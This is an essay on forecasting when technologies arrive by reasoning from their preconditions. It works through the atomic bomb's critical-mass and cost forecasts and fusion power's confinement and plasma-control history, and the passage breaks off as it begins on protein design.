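The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worked out the role of the rare isotope uranium-235 in February 1939, while visiting Princeton. According to the magazine Inference, he concluded, much to his relief, that nobody could produce nuclear weapons. His colleague John Wheeler, in *Bohr in America*, recalls Bohr saying on 16 March that a bomb could be made, but that it would take "the entire efforts of a country". Edward Teller, in *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, remembers Bohr saying that it could not be done "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory".

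Wheeler and Teller both told these stories in 1996, and the versions differ on a point that matters for forecasting. In Wheeler's version, Bohr said how much effort a bomb would require, while in Teller's he said it could not be done and mentioned that effort only as an absurd exception. The effort required does not determine when a bomb will be built, so Bohr's listeners could conclude that it was far off only by assuming that no country would make the effort. That assumption was reasonable in March 1939, six months before the war, but it was about politics, and Bohr's physics did not support it.

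### A mistaken estimate that started a programme

Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. They put the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 600 grams, but the modern value is about 46 kilograms, some 77 times as much (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*).

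Separating so little material looked manageable. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that they could not reliably estimate the cost of a plant but that it was "certainly not prohibitive". They thought separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. Their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who began, by their own account, with "more skepticism than belief". By the summer of 1941 the committee had decided that a bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that the bomb would contain about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235, that the separation plant would cost about £5 million, and that the plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944.

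Historians of physics still argue about how Frisch and Peierls went wrong. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (European Physical Journal H, March 2026) identifies two physically wrong assumptions. The memorandum left out the known tendency of neutrons to bounce off uranium nuclei, and it assumed that the chance of a neutron splitting a nucleus was twenty times the value known in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the result a "gross underestimate" but argues that the figure behind it was "not unreasonable at the time". Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) describes the analysis as fundamentally sound. All three papers accept that the mistake was large but disagree about whether it was excusable.

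The conclusion that a bomb was feasible held despite the mistake because it required only that a very large plant could produce the critical mass, even if that was well above 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls had also warned that a larger critical size would make the work harder, and that experimenters could settle the question once they had separated a small amount of uranium. Their advice to find out was good whatever the answer, but their remark about the cost depended on the answer, and that remark may have been what persuaded people. A sceptical committee told in 1940 that a bomb needed 46 kilograms might have put the idea aside until after the war, in which case the mistake brought the bomb forward.

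Expectations in Germany were much less consistent. On 6 August 1945 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, refused to believe the news from Hiroshima because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that his earlier estimates had ranged from ten kilograms to several tons, and that his colleague Otto Hahn immediately reminded him that he had once said 50 kilograms. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) concludes that he apparently made no calculation for a bomb until that month. But ignorance of the critical mass cannot fully explain why Germany failed to build a bomb, since an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, which includes the correct value.

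### The forecast of November 1941

In the United States, a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the subject three times in 1941. In May, Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that separating enough uranium would take three to five years on an optimistic view, and that bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. In its third report, dated 6 November, the committee was more definite and expected bombs "in significant quantity within three or four years" if the country put all possible effort into them (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated that a separation plant would cost roughly $50 million to $100 million and that other costs would be about $30 million. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* gives the same range for the plant.

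This report and the British one were not wholly independent. The technical appendices to the November report use a secret British calculation and describe a British design for a separation plant. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, treats the two reports as independent evaluations because the Americans on the committee had not received the British review, but the reports' agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than he implies.

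The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August, three years and nine months after the report. Whether bombs then existed in "significant quantity" is debatable. The Hiroshima bomb was the only one made from uranium-235, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the second only towards the end of the year (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). The report's forecast looks better if plutonium bombs count, since two had been used by 9 August and a further bomb went unused.

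Other forecasts from the same period erred towards optimism.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Academy committee | Hardly before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
| November 1941 | Academy committee | Late 1944 to late 1945, with all possible effort |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush, head of US wartime research | Possible in 1944 |
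| May 1942 | Heads of the American research programmes | Six bombs by July 1944 |
| December 1942 | Bush | Possible in the first half of 1945, unlikely sooner |

The Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research* reports Bush's forecast for 1944, which followed early laboratory success with one method of separation. None of the forecasts in the table was later than the actual date. Bohr is not in the table because he gave no date, which is common among people who argue from the difficulty of a precondition.

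The Academy committee's cost forecast was far less accurate. The three plants that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1 billion to the end of 1945, ten to twenty times the forecast for a separation plant. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $512 million for the gaseous diffusion plant, $478 million for the electromagnetic plant and $16 million for the thermal diffusion plant. Some of the gap comes from running costs, which these figures include and the forecast left out, but building the electromagnetic plant alone cost $303 million. Planners' estimates were still much too low a year later. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* gives a construction estimate of $100 million in December 1942 and a final cost of $500 million.

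The committee had made its date conditional on all possible effort. When the work turned out to be harder than expected, the government largely kept to the schedule by spending more than the committee had estimated. If the budget had been fixed at $130 million, the date would have slipped.

### How hard the separation was

The electromagnetic plant had almost 22,000 operating staff in August 1945, and employment at the gaseous diffusion plant had peaked at just over 25,000 that May, according to the K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee*. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) puts the whole project's peak workforce at 125,310 and estimates that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on it during the war.

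Bohr was right that no laboratory or company could do the job, and that a government would have to organise a new industry for it. Wheeler remarked that even one country was not enough, since Britain and Canada both contributed to the American programme. But Bohr exaggerated the scale of the effort, as Wellerstein puts the cost of the bomb at a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war.

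For almost three years after Bohr's judgement, hardly anyone tried. Smyth records that the first American government money, in February 1940, was $6,000. By November 1941 officials had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Spending then rose to $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, according to official monthly accounts that a reader, Stan Norris, posted under Wellerstein's article. At the 1942 rate, the project would have taken more than a century to spend the $1.89 billion it had cost by the end of 1945. This calculation exaggerates the delay, because much of the money was spent on speeding up the work and a slower programme would have been cheaper. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated from the effort of 1940 would have put the bomb decades away, and would have been right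 if the effort had not grown.

### Several methods at once

The money also let the Americans avoid choosing a method too early. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* describes the choice facing James Conant, the chemist who advised on the project, in May 1942. There were three methods of separating uranium and one of making plutonium, and none was clearly the best. Conant could back one and risk having no bomb if he chose badly, or he could back what he called a "Napoleonic" programme on all fronts, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He recommended pursuing all four methods, mainly because he feared Germany. He reasoned that if several methods were likely to work, the Germans would probably succeed with one, and a three-month delay might be fatal.

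Pursuing several methods at once makes sense when time matters more than money. Suppose each of four methods has a 40 per cent chance of working by a given date. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works by then is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. The real gain was smaller, because some problems, such as shortages of skilled people, could delay every method.

Expert opinion was a poor guide to the best method. The Academy committee had called two methods "definitely adequate", the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion. Conant dropped the centrifuge in October 1942 as the "weakest horse", and the designers of the diffusion plant struggled for two more years to make its most important component. The MAUD Committee's 1941 report had backed only gaseous diffusion and, according to the Department of Energy, dismissed the electromagnetic method. The Academy committee had valued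 electromagnetic separation mainly as a way to get samples for experiments. In late 1942 an American review committee doubted that the method could ever produce enough uranium to matter and wanted only a small plant. Conant disagreed, and the compromise was a plant of intermediate size, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. The electromagnetic plant produced the uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb.

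The two diffusion plants partly enriched the uranium, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The methods had started as competing alternatives but became stages of one process, so a method could help even if it could not complete the enrichment alone. The timing model misses this advantage of parallel work because it assumes that each route either has everything it needs or has to wait.

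It also assumes that the remaining work starts only when the last precondition is in place. Builders broke ground on the gaseous diffusion plant in 1943 without a usable version of the missing component, and by April 1944 the first sections were ready for testing without it. When the engineers had an acceptable version, most of the plant was already standing, and production began in February 1945. Building early risked public money, but the builders reduced the risk a little by starting with the power station, which the government could have sold if the process failed.

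### Plutonium as a second route

Plutonium, an element that nuclear reactors make from the common isotope of uranium, can replace uranium-235 in a bomb. Compton's committee mentioned this possibility in May 1941, calling plutonium "element 94". The British also knew of it but, as Smyth explains, wanted to concentrate their limited manpower on uranium-235. The Americans had the resources to pursue both, and spent $390 million on plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State. The test of 16 July 1945 and the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August both used plutonium.

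Separating uranium-235 was not necessary for an atomic bomb. If every separation plant had failed and the work on plutonium had gone on as it did, the first nuclear explosion would have happened on the same day. The difficulty of separation could still delay the bomb, which would probably have come sooner if uranium-235 had been plentiful in 1943. But that delay could last only until July 1945, when the plutonium bomb was tested.

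Nobody could have counted on this. When Bohr gave his judgement in March 1939, nobody was considering plutonium as a bomb material, and in 1942 Conant was still "boggled" by the idea of planning around an element that nobody had produced in visible quantities. Scientific difficulties with the plutonium bomb later ended hopes of having it ready in the late spring of 1945, and uranium remained a valuable backup until the test.

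Plutonium did not offer a cheap way round Bohr's objection either. Hanford alone cost three times what the Academy committee had allowed for the whole programme. Bohr would have been more accurate had he claimed only that any bomb needed kilograms of a material that only a huge industrial effort could supply. That precondition applied to both uranium-235 and plutonium, and it was as hard to meet as he thought. It delayed the bomb by only a few years because a government decided to meet it.

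### Why the effort worked

Governments rarely make such decisions. Conant thought that only a German atomic bomb could alter the outcome of the war, and President Roosevelt agreed. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved spending on four methods, and his key question was whether the money was available. Few technologies have a sponsor that rich and that frightened, so a forecaster who cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent has to explain who would pay for the new technology.

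The money also arrived when people already knew roughly what to build. The Academy committee considered the explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The two separation methods it called "adequate" both ran into serious engineering trouble within months, but other methods were available, and the problems were mostly of a kind that engineers and factories could work on. Plasma physicists have worked on fusion power for far longer and made much slower progress.

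In November 1941 the committee still asked for only "some millions of dollars" at first, to build and test trial separators and to measure the properties of a small amount of separated uranium. The engineers did not yet know enough to spend the full sum.

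## Fusion power and the control of plasma

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun. Most projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine to form helium and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice takes a temperature of about 100 million °C or more. Fuel that hot is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei.

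A plasma that touches a solid wall cools down and damages the wall. The tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets, keeps plasma away from the wall better than any other magnetic device so far. Sceptics argue that fusion power is far off because nobody can control the plasma well enough. They have been right that it was far off, since no fusion machine has supplied a grid with electricity after more than seventy years of research, but this does not show that poor control caused the delay.

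### Density, temperature and confinement time

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic research centre at Harwell, calculated what a useful fusion reactor would need. The modern version of his argument compares the heat a plasma makes with the heat it loses. Suppose each cubic metre contains n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, at temperature T. The helium nuclei stay in the plasma and heat it, while the neutrons escape. Per cubic metre:

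*heating by fusion = ¼ × n² × reactivity × energy of one helium nucleus*

*heat lost = 3 × n × T ÷ τ*

The reactivity measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. The confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose all its heat at the present rate of leakage. The plasma keeps itself hot if the heating at least equals the loss. Rearranging, and multiplying both sides by T, gives:

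*n × T × τ ≥ 12 × T² ÷ (reactivity × energy of one helium nucleus)*

The left-hand side is the *triple product* of density, temperature and confinement time. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, the reactivity rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side hardly changes and one target value applies across the range. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, also count the energy that the plasma radiates away. They find that a plasma at about 160 million degrees sustains itself, a state called ignition, once the triple product reaches 2.9 × 10²¹ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre. A plasma that releases only as much fusion energy as it absorbs in heating needs about a sixth of that.

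Density and confinement time can make up for each other. A tokamak holds a very thin plasma that keeps its heat for up to about a second, while a laser can crush a pellet of fuel to enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. Neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature, because below about 50 million degrees a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei from fusion return to it. The *Lawson criterion* for ignition therefore requires both a high enough temperature and a high enough product of density and confinement time.

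### Three meanings of break-even

The usual measure of success is the gain, Q, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma or fuel pellet. A gain above 1 is the first of three milestones that forecasters often confuse. The second is a plant that makes more electricity than it uses, and the third is electricity at a competitive price.

A gain of 1 is not enough for net electricity, because a plant loses energy both when it turns electricity into heating and when it turns heat back into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give the relation:

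*electricity sent to the grid ÷ electricity used = (generating efficiency × heating efficiency × (Q + 1)) − 1*

They assume a typical generating efficiency of 40 per cent, and a heating efficiency of 70 per cent for magnetic machines and 10 per cent for lasers. The plant then breaks even at a gain of about 2.6 with magnets and 24 with lasers. A practical plant needs a much higher gain because it has to sell most of the electricity it generates.

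| Milestone | Gain needed with magnets | Gain needed with lasers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fusion energy than heating energy | 1 | 1 | Lasers passed it in December 2022 |
| More electricity out than in | about 2.6 | about 24 | Nobody has done it |
| Practical power | about 20 | about 100 | Nobody has done it |

These figures depend on the design. A machine that recovered 95 per cent of its output as electricity and turned 90 per cent of the electricity it used into heating could supply a grid with a gain of only 0.5. The American company Helion plans to recover energy directly through its magnets, which is one reason its progress is hard to compare with a tokamak's.

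Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has passed the first milestone. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that it achieved a gain of 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. But the lasers take roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver about 2 megajoules of light, so even the April 2025 shot released only about 3 per cent of the energy that the laboratory drew from the grid. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the term fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment" for a machine that brings this figure to 100 per cent.

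### Forecasts and measured progress

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He had little to base a date on, since Lawson did not write his report until that December and the British government kept it secret until 1957. That year the largest British machine, ZETA, reached a triple product of about 9 × 10¹⁴, roughly three million times too low for ignition. In January 1958 its scientists announced that they had probably achieved fusion by heating, but within months they found that instabilities in the plasma had produced most of the neutrons.

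Progress after that was fast. Wurzel and Hsu collected published results from dozens of machines, including these:

| Year | Machine | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
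| 2021 | JET, Britain | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From 1969 to 1995 the tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average, but it has not risen since. Extrapolating this 26-year trend in 1995 would have wrongly predicted that tokamaks would reach ITER's planned value in about 2001.

The triple product is an imperfect measure. TFTR set its record with a plasma far hotter than a reactor needs, and its gain was only 0.27. JET's 1997 plasma had a lower triple product but a gain of 0.64, still the highest of any tokamak. The flat record also does not reflect progress on duration. JET's later campaigns focused on long pulses and rehearsing for ITER, and in 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in one pulse, the most of any magnetic machine. In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X, a German machine of a different type, reached the highest triple product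 yet for a long pulse and held it for 43 seconds, according to World Nuclear News' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new fusion performance records*.

But the curve went flat mainly because nobody finished a larger tokamak. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, recalls that ITER's partners first expected it to cost €5.9 billion and to start operating in 2016. Under the project's 2024 schedule, research will start in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039. Construction is now about six months ahead of that schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). In November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the chamber's nine sections into place, but the crew must still weld the sections into one sealed vessel.

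At NIF, by contrast, the key variable, laser energy, was almost sufficient by 2012, but control of the implosion came ten years later, the clearest lag in the history of fusion. NIF's managers had aimed for ignition by 2012, and by that summer the lasers were delivering 1.8 megajoules, close to the energy that later succeeded. The fuel released only a few thousandths of that energy because the pellets did not collapse evenly. Researchers spent the next decade making smoother pellets, changing the shape of the laser pulse and balancing the beams. In August 2021 the centre of a pellet ignited and the burn spread to the fuel around it, for a gain of about 0.7. Sixteen months later, slightly more laser energy and a thicker pellet raised the gain above 1.

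### What controlling a plasma involves

A hot plasma in a magnetic field is always moving. Small eddies carry heat from the centre to the edge, which shortens the confinement time. Larger distortions can bend the whole column of plasma or tear and reconnect the magnetic field inside it. When confinement is good, the edge may also release bursts of heat, many times a second in some machines. Operators respond by adjusting the magnet currents and aiming heat, particles or pellets of frozen fuel at particular parts of the plasma.

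The worst failure is a *disruption*, in which the plasma loses its heat within thousandths of a second and its electric current then collapses. In a machine of ITER's size, this would deposit several hundred megajoules on the walls and push on the vessel with a force of thousands of tonnes. It might also create a beam of fast electrons able to melt metal. Small experiments routinely survive disruptions, but a power plant could tolerate very few, so a success rate that is acceptable in a laboratory may be too low for commercial use.

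Heat is a problem even in normal operation. About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma with the helium nuclei and must leave through the exhaust, along with the heat that operators add. At ITER's planned output of 500 megawatts and gain of 10, this comes to about 150 megawatts. Unless the plasma radiates much of this heat away first, the heat will land on narrow strips of armour at the bottom of the chamber.

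Machine learning has improved some aspects of plasma control. In 2022 researchers from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in simulation, then used it to control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held plasmas in several shapes, including two separate plasmas in one chamber. In 2024 a group led from Princeton used a neural network on an American tokamak to predict tearing instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma to avoid them. Both systems ran on existing machines and learned from simulations or records of past pulses. Nobody has such records for a self-heating plasma in a machine the size of ITER, where the first mistakes could be expensive.

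Operators do not always need to understand a phenomenon before they can use it. In 1982 physicists discovered that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat better once the heating power passes a threshold. They named the improved state H-mode, for high confinement, and used it for four decades without being able to calculate the threshold reliably. JET set its record gain in H-mode in 1997, despite this gap in understanding. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a new Swiss model that calculates the threshold reliably.

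Some routes also avoid particular control problems, so although every route needs some form of confinement, no single method of control is necessary. Wendelstein 7-X is a stellarator, a machine whose twisted magnets hold the plasma without driving a large current through it. This design largely avoids disruptions, but the magnets are very hard to make. Laser fusion avoids disruptions too, but it has the problem of making the fuel implode evenly.

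### Stronger magnets

Instabilities typically limit the pressure of a tokamak plasma to a few per cent of the magnetic field's pressure. Magnetic pressure grows with the square of the field strength, and fusion power per cubic metre grows with the square of the plasma pressure. Doubling the field strength therefore allows up to sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume, even without better control of instabilities.

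For decades the available superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, limited large machines to modest magnetic fields. ITER's field at the centre of the plasma will be 5.3 tesla. In 1986 physicists discovered superconductors that work in much stronger fields, and over the following decades manufacturers learned to make them as long tapes. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company, is using them for SPARC, a tokamak with a field of 12.2 tesla and about one-fortieth of ITER's plasma volume. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) writes that plasma physicists who reviewed the early plans doubted only whether CFS could build the magnets. The company successfully tested a large prototype magnet in 2021 and had tested 13 of the finished main magnets by August 2026.

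In SPARC, too, one condition could substitute for another, with a stronger magnetic field making up for weaker confinement. According to Shankland, its operators could reach a gain above 1 by running the magnets at full strength with the plasma in its ordinary state, or by using a weaker field and putting the plasma into H-mode, which confines it better. CFS designed the machine for a gain above 10, so it could miss that target and still exceed 1. In August 2026 the company expected to start SPARC within months, but producing a first plasma is not the same as reaching a gain above 1, and NIF's missed 2012 deadline is a reason to wait for the measurement.

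Even if stronger magnets solve the problem of confinement, builders still need better control of exhaust heat and disruptions. Measurements on several tokamaks suggest that the exhaust heat falls on a narrower strip as the field around the plasma rises. A compact machine also has less wall over which to spread the energy of a disruption.

### Fusion as a counterexample to flight

In 2021, a reader called Bucky commented on Kokotajlo's essay about birds and aeroplanes, asking whether other technologies might support the opposite lesson from flight and suggesting fusion as an example. Bucky wrote new lines for the essay's two characters. Longs, the pessimist, says that sustained fusion happens only in stars and that doing it in anything smaller will involve many unknowns. Shorty, the optimist, replies that temperature and pressure are the key parameters, that a tokamak should be able to achieve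 them, and that any loss of control over the plasma can be fixed with better magnets. Shorty's confidence was supposed to look foolish because fusion power had not arrived.

Kokotajlo replied that the complexity of plasma control does not come from nature's design, because a star is simple, and that his essay had attacked only arguments from the complexity of nature. But he conceded that, with hindsight, control seemed to be a key variable in its own right, because fusion machines had matched the Sun's temperature and pressure some time ago. He thought more engine power had made aircraft easier to control, but guessed that higher temperature and pressure do not make a plasma easier to control. He saw this as a reason AI might be more like flight than fusion.

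Another reader, Veedrac, disagreed about the physics. He argued that the Sun produces little power for its volume, so matching its conditions would not give a useful reactor even with perfect control. Progress depended on temperature, pressure and whatever else determines the gain, and researchers had not got far enough. He expected that, in hindsight, control would seem to have had little effect on the long-run timeline. Kokotajlo accepted this and withdrew fusion as a counterexample, saying he assumed Veedrac knew more about the subject. Veedrac replied that he was by no means an expert. He pointed to the new superconducting magnets and granted that instabilities and neutron damage were real practical concerns, but expected these concerns to be "second-order difficulties in the long run", as wing shape was for flight.

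Veedrac was right that the Sun produces little power for its volume. Its centre produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, much like a compost heap, while ITER is planned to produce 500 megawatts in a vessel of 1,400 cubic metres, or about 360,000 watts per cubic metre. The Sun stays hot because it is huge and loses heat very slowly. Both men were wrong, however, to accept that fusion machines had matched the Sun's pressure as well as its temperature. Tokamak plasmas have been more than thirty times hotter than the Sun's centre, but the pressure at the centre of TFTR's record plasma, calculated from Wurzel and Hsu's figures, was about six atmospheres, compared with some 250 billion in the Sun. Only laser implosions come close to the Sun's pressure.

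Kokotajlo's guess about temperature and pressure was mostly right. More heating usually shortens the confinement time, and higher pressure pushes the plasma towards instability. H-mode is a partial exception, because extra heating brings on a calmer state, but further heating in that state still shortens the confinement time. However, temperature and pressure are poor choices for the key variable, because they are results that a builder wants, as speed and altitude are in aviation. Builders can increase the magnetic field and the size of the machine, and both lengthen the confinement time and allow more fusion power. In this respect fusion resembles flight more closely than Kokotajlo supposed, and Shorty's line about better magnets describes CFS's plan.

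Veedrac's claim that control is second-order is harder to judge, because "control" can mean two things. If it means keeping heat in, it was a first-order obstacle. By the mid-1990s tokamaks had reached higher temperatures than a reactor needs, but TFTR's product of density and confinement time was still about nine times too low for ignition. If it means preventing instabilities and disruptions, Veedrac may turn out to be right that it is second-order for reaching a gain above 1. His claim is much less convincing for a power plant that has to run for months. NIF's lost decade also counts against it, although his argument was mainly about magnetic machines.

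Veedrac also pointed out that hydrogen bombs release fusion energy with almost no control, and that a plant could in principle use them to heat water. American scientists studied such a scheme in the 1970s, with explosions in underground caverns. Controlled plasma is therefore necessary only for fusion power that a country would accept and could afford. That is the milestone most people mean, but acceptance and affordability are preconditions that have nothing to do with plasma.

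### What good confinement leaves undone

Robert Hirsch directed the US government's fusion programme in the 1970s. In a letter to Physics Today, *Necessary and sufficient conditions for practical fusion power* (Hirsch, 2017), he accepted that a reactor must release much more energy than it takes to heat and confine the plasma, but said this was not sufficient. A panel of the American electricity industry had set three further conditions in 1994: attractive economics, simple regulation and public acceptance. Hirsch argued that tokamaks of ITER's type fail all three.

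His main evidence on cost was a 1994 study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It compared an early ITER design with a fission reactor of about the same power and found that ITER's core had over 60 times the mass. He also expected neutrons to make the structure highly radioactive, and regulators to demand a large containment building in case the superconducting magnets failed and released their energy.

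Steven Cowley, a former head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied at the journal's invitation in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for practical fusion power* (2017). He agreed that ITER will not prove fusion economical, but thought it far too early to say that tokamaks fail. He wrote that the mass of the core is only one part of the cost, and that European designs from 2006 implied electricity at 3 to 9 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, though he would not take any such estimate too seriously. Special steels could reduce the activated material to low-level waste after 100 years. Studies of ITER had found that a magnet failure would not breach the vacuum vessel. He also named breeding and storing tritium as a difficulty that Hirsch had left out.

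Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. Based on the energy each reaction releases, a plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms, more than the world's civilian stock. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so a plant that loses any neutrons needs a material that multiplies the rest. No fusion machine has yet bred the tritium it burns. The neutrons also carry four-fifths of the reaction's energy and knock atoms in the walls out of place. Engineers have no neutron source that reproduces years of this damage at full strength.

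Later events have partly contradicted both men. Hirsch expected American regulators to treat fusion plants much like fission reactors, but in 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate them under its lighter rules for radioactive materials and particle accelerators. Hirsch also said ITER's cost had risen about tenfold, while Cowley said the true increase was much lower. Feore's figure of about €20 billion for 2016, some three and a half times the original, supports Cowley. But by October 2025 European auditors put the contribution of Europe, the largest of ITER's seven partners, at €25.8 billion alone. Cowley also wrote that only ITER could achieve a self-sustaining burn within two decades, but four years later NIF ignited a pellet by a method he had not taken into account.

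Hirsch proposed changing the fuel to hydrogen and boron, a reaction that releases no neutrons directly. This would remove much of the remaining work but make the precondition far harder to meet. Wurzel and Hsu's table of the triple products that various fuels require lists no value for hydrogen and boron, even at a gain of 1, because under their assumptions such a plasma radiates too much energy. Many private companies have made a similar but less extreme trade. Wurzel and Hsu note that most of them chose approaches with worse plasma results so far than tokamaks, in the hope of a cheaper plant.

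The sceptic's conclusion about commercial power therefore has more support than the argument from plasma control alone provides. Even if someone solved control today, builders would still need to test materials, breed tritium, keep a plant running and bring down its cost. They can do only some of this before a plasma burns steadily, so the remaining work is likely to take many years.

### How much of the delay was a shortage of money

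Supporters of fusion often reply that governments never paid for the programme that the forecasts assumed. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan with five levels of spending. It expected a demonstration power plant in 1990 under a maximum effort and in 2005 under a moderate one. At the lowest level, it thought a plant might never be built. From the 1980s the programme received even less than that level. A 1980 law set the turn of the century as the goal for a demonstration plant, but Congress did not provide the money.

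These forecasts were conditional, like the Academy committee's forecast for the atomic bomb, and the condition was not met. They therefore did not fail as Bhabha's did, but nobody has reason to trust them, because the planners were guessing at the cost of machines that no one had designed in detail. ITER has shown how wrong such guesses can be. Wartime officials could switch between methods that already worked on a small scale, whereas in 1976 the best tokamak was still short of ignition by a factor of about a thousand.

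Engineers finished a full design for ITER in 1998, but the partners found it too expensive, the United States withdrew for several years, and the remaining members asked for a smaller machine. They signed the agreement to build it in 2006, after a long dispute over the site. Money and politics account for most of that eight-year delay. The start of operation then slipped eighteen years, from 2016 to 2034, even though the partners had committed to paying. Tight budgets contributed, but so did faulty welds, cracked cooling pipes and difficulty fitting together parts from seven partners. Had construction started in 1998, it would probably have run into many of the same problems.

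More money would have helped least with advances made outside fusion research. Fusion laboratories did not discover the new superconductors, and no budget in the 1980s could have bought SPARC's magnets. The government funded NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research, and even with its lasers built, NIF needed ten more years to reach ignition. A shortage of money probably explains a good part of the gap between the tokamaks of the 1990s and a gain above 1, but much less of the wait for a commercial plant.

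Money is now less scarce. The EU's research commissioner puts global venture capital investment in fusion at €11.5 billion, and Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reports one company's latest round. Target dates still differ widely. Helion aims to supply its first power to the grid in 2028, according to Blum (2026) in *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*. Helion (2026) announced in February that its prototype had run on deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. That temperature is high enough for a reactor, but it does not establish the gain without the density and confinement time. The European Commission's strategy of December 2026 is more cautious. Feore reports that it aims to have the regulations, industry and finance for commercial plants in place by 2034 but sets no date for generating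 electricity. Two pilot facilities should open in the early 2030s, but neither will generate electricity.

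## Protein design and the prediction of folding

Engineers designed new proteins long before anybody solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold, even though design had seemed to depend on it. Fusion power differs because every route to it needs some form of confinement.

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, and the order of the amino acids in the chain is the protein's *sequence*. Most chains fold into a definite shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The milestone in this case is a new protein that folds into a shape its designer chose.

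The *folding problem* is to work out a protein's shape from its sequence. If each link of a 100-link chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins of that size fold in seconds or less. In the late 1960s the biologist Cyrus Levinthal argued from numbers like these that a chain cannot be trying shapes at random and must follow some preferred path. Nobody knew how to compute that path.

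Designing a protein seems to require predicting how it will fold, since it is hard to choose a sequence for a shape without knowing what shape a sequence will take. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) recall in *Protein engineering*, a status report by several dozen specialists, that predicting folding once looked like a prerequisite for design, and that critics in the 1980s called protein engineering a "pipe-dream".

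### Drexler's reply

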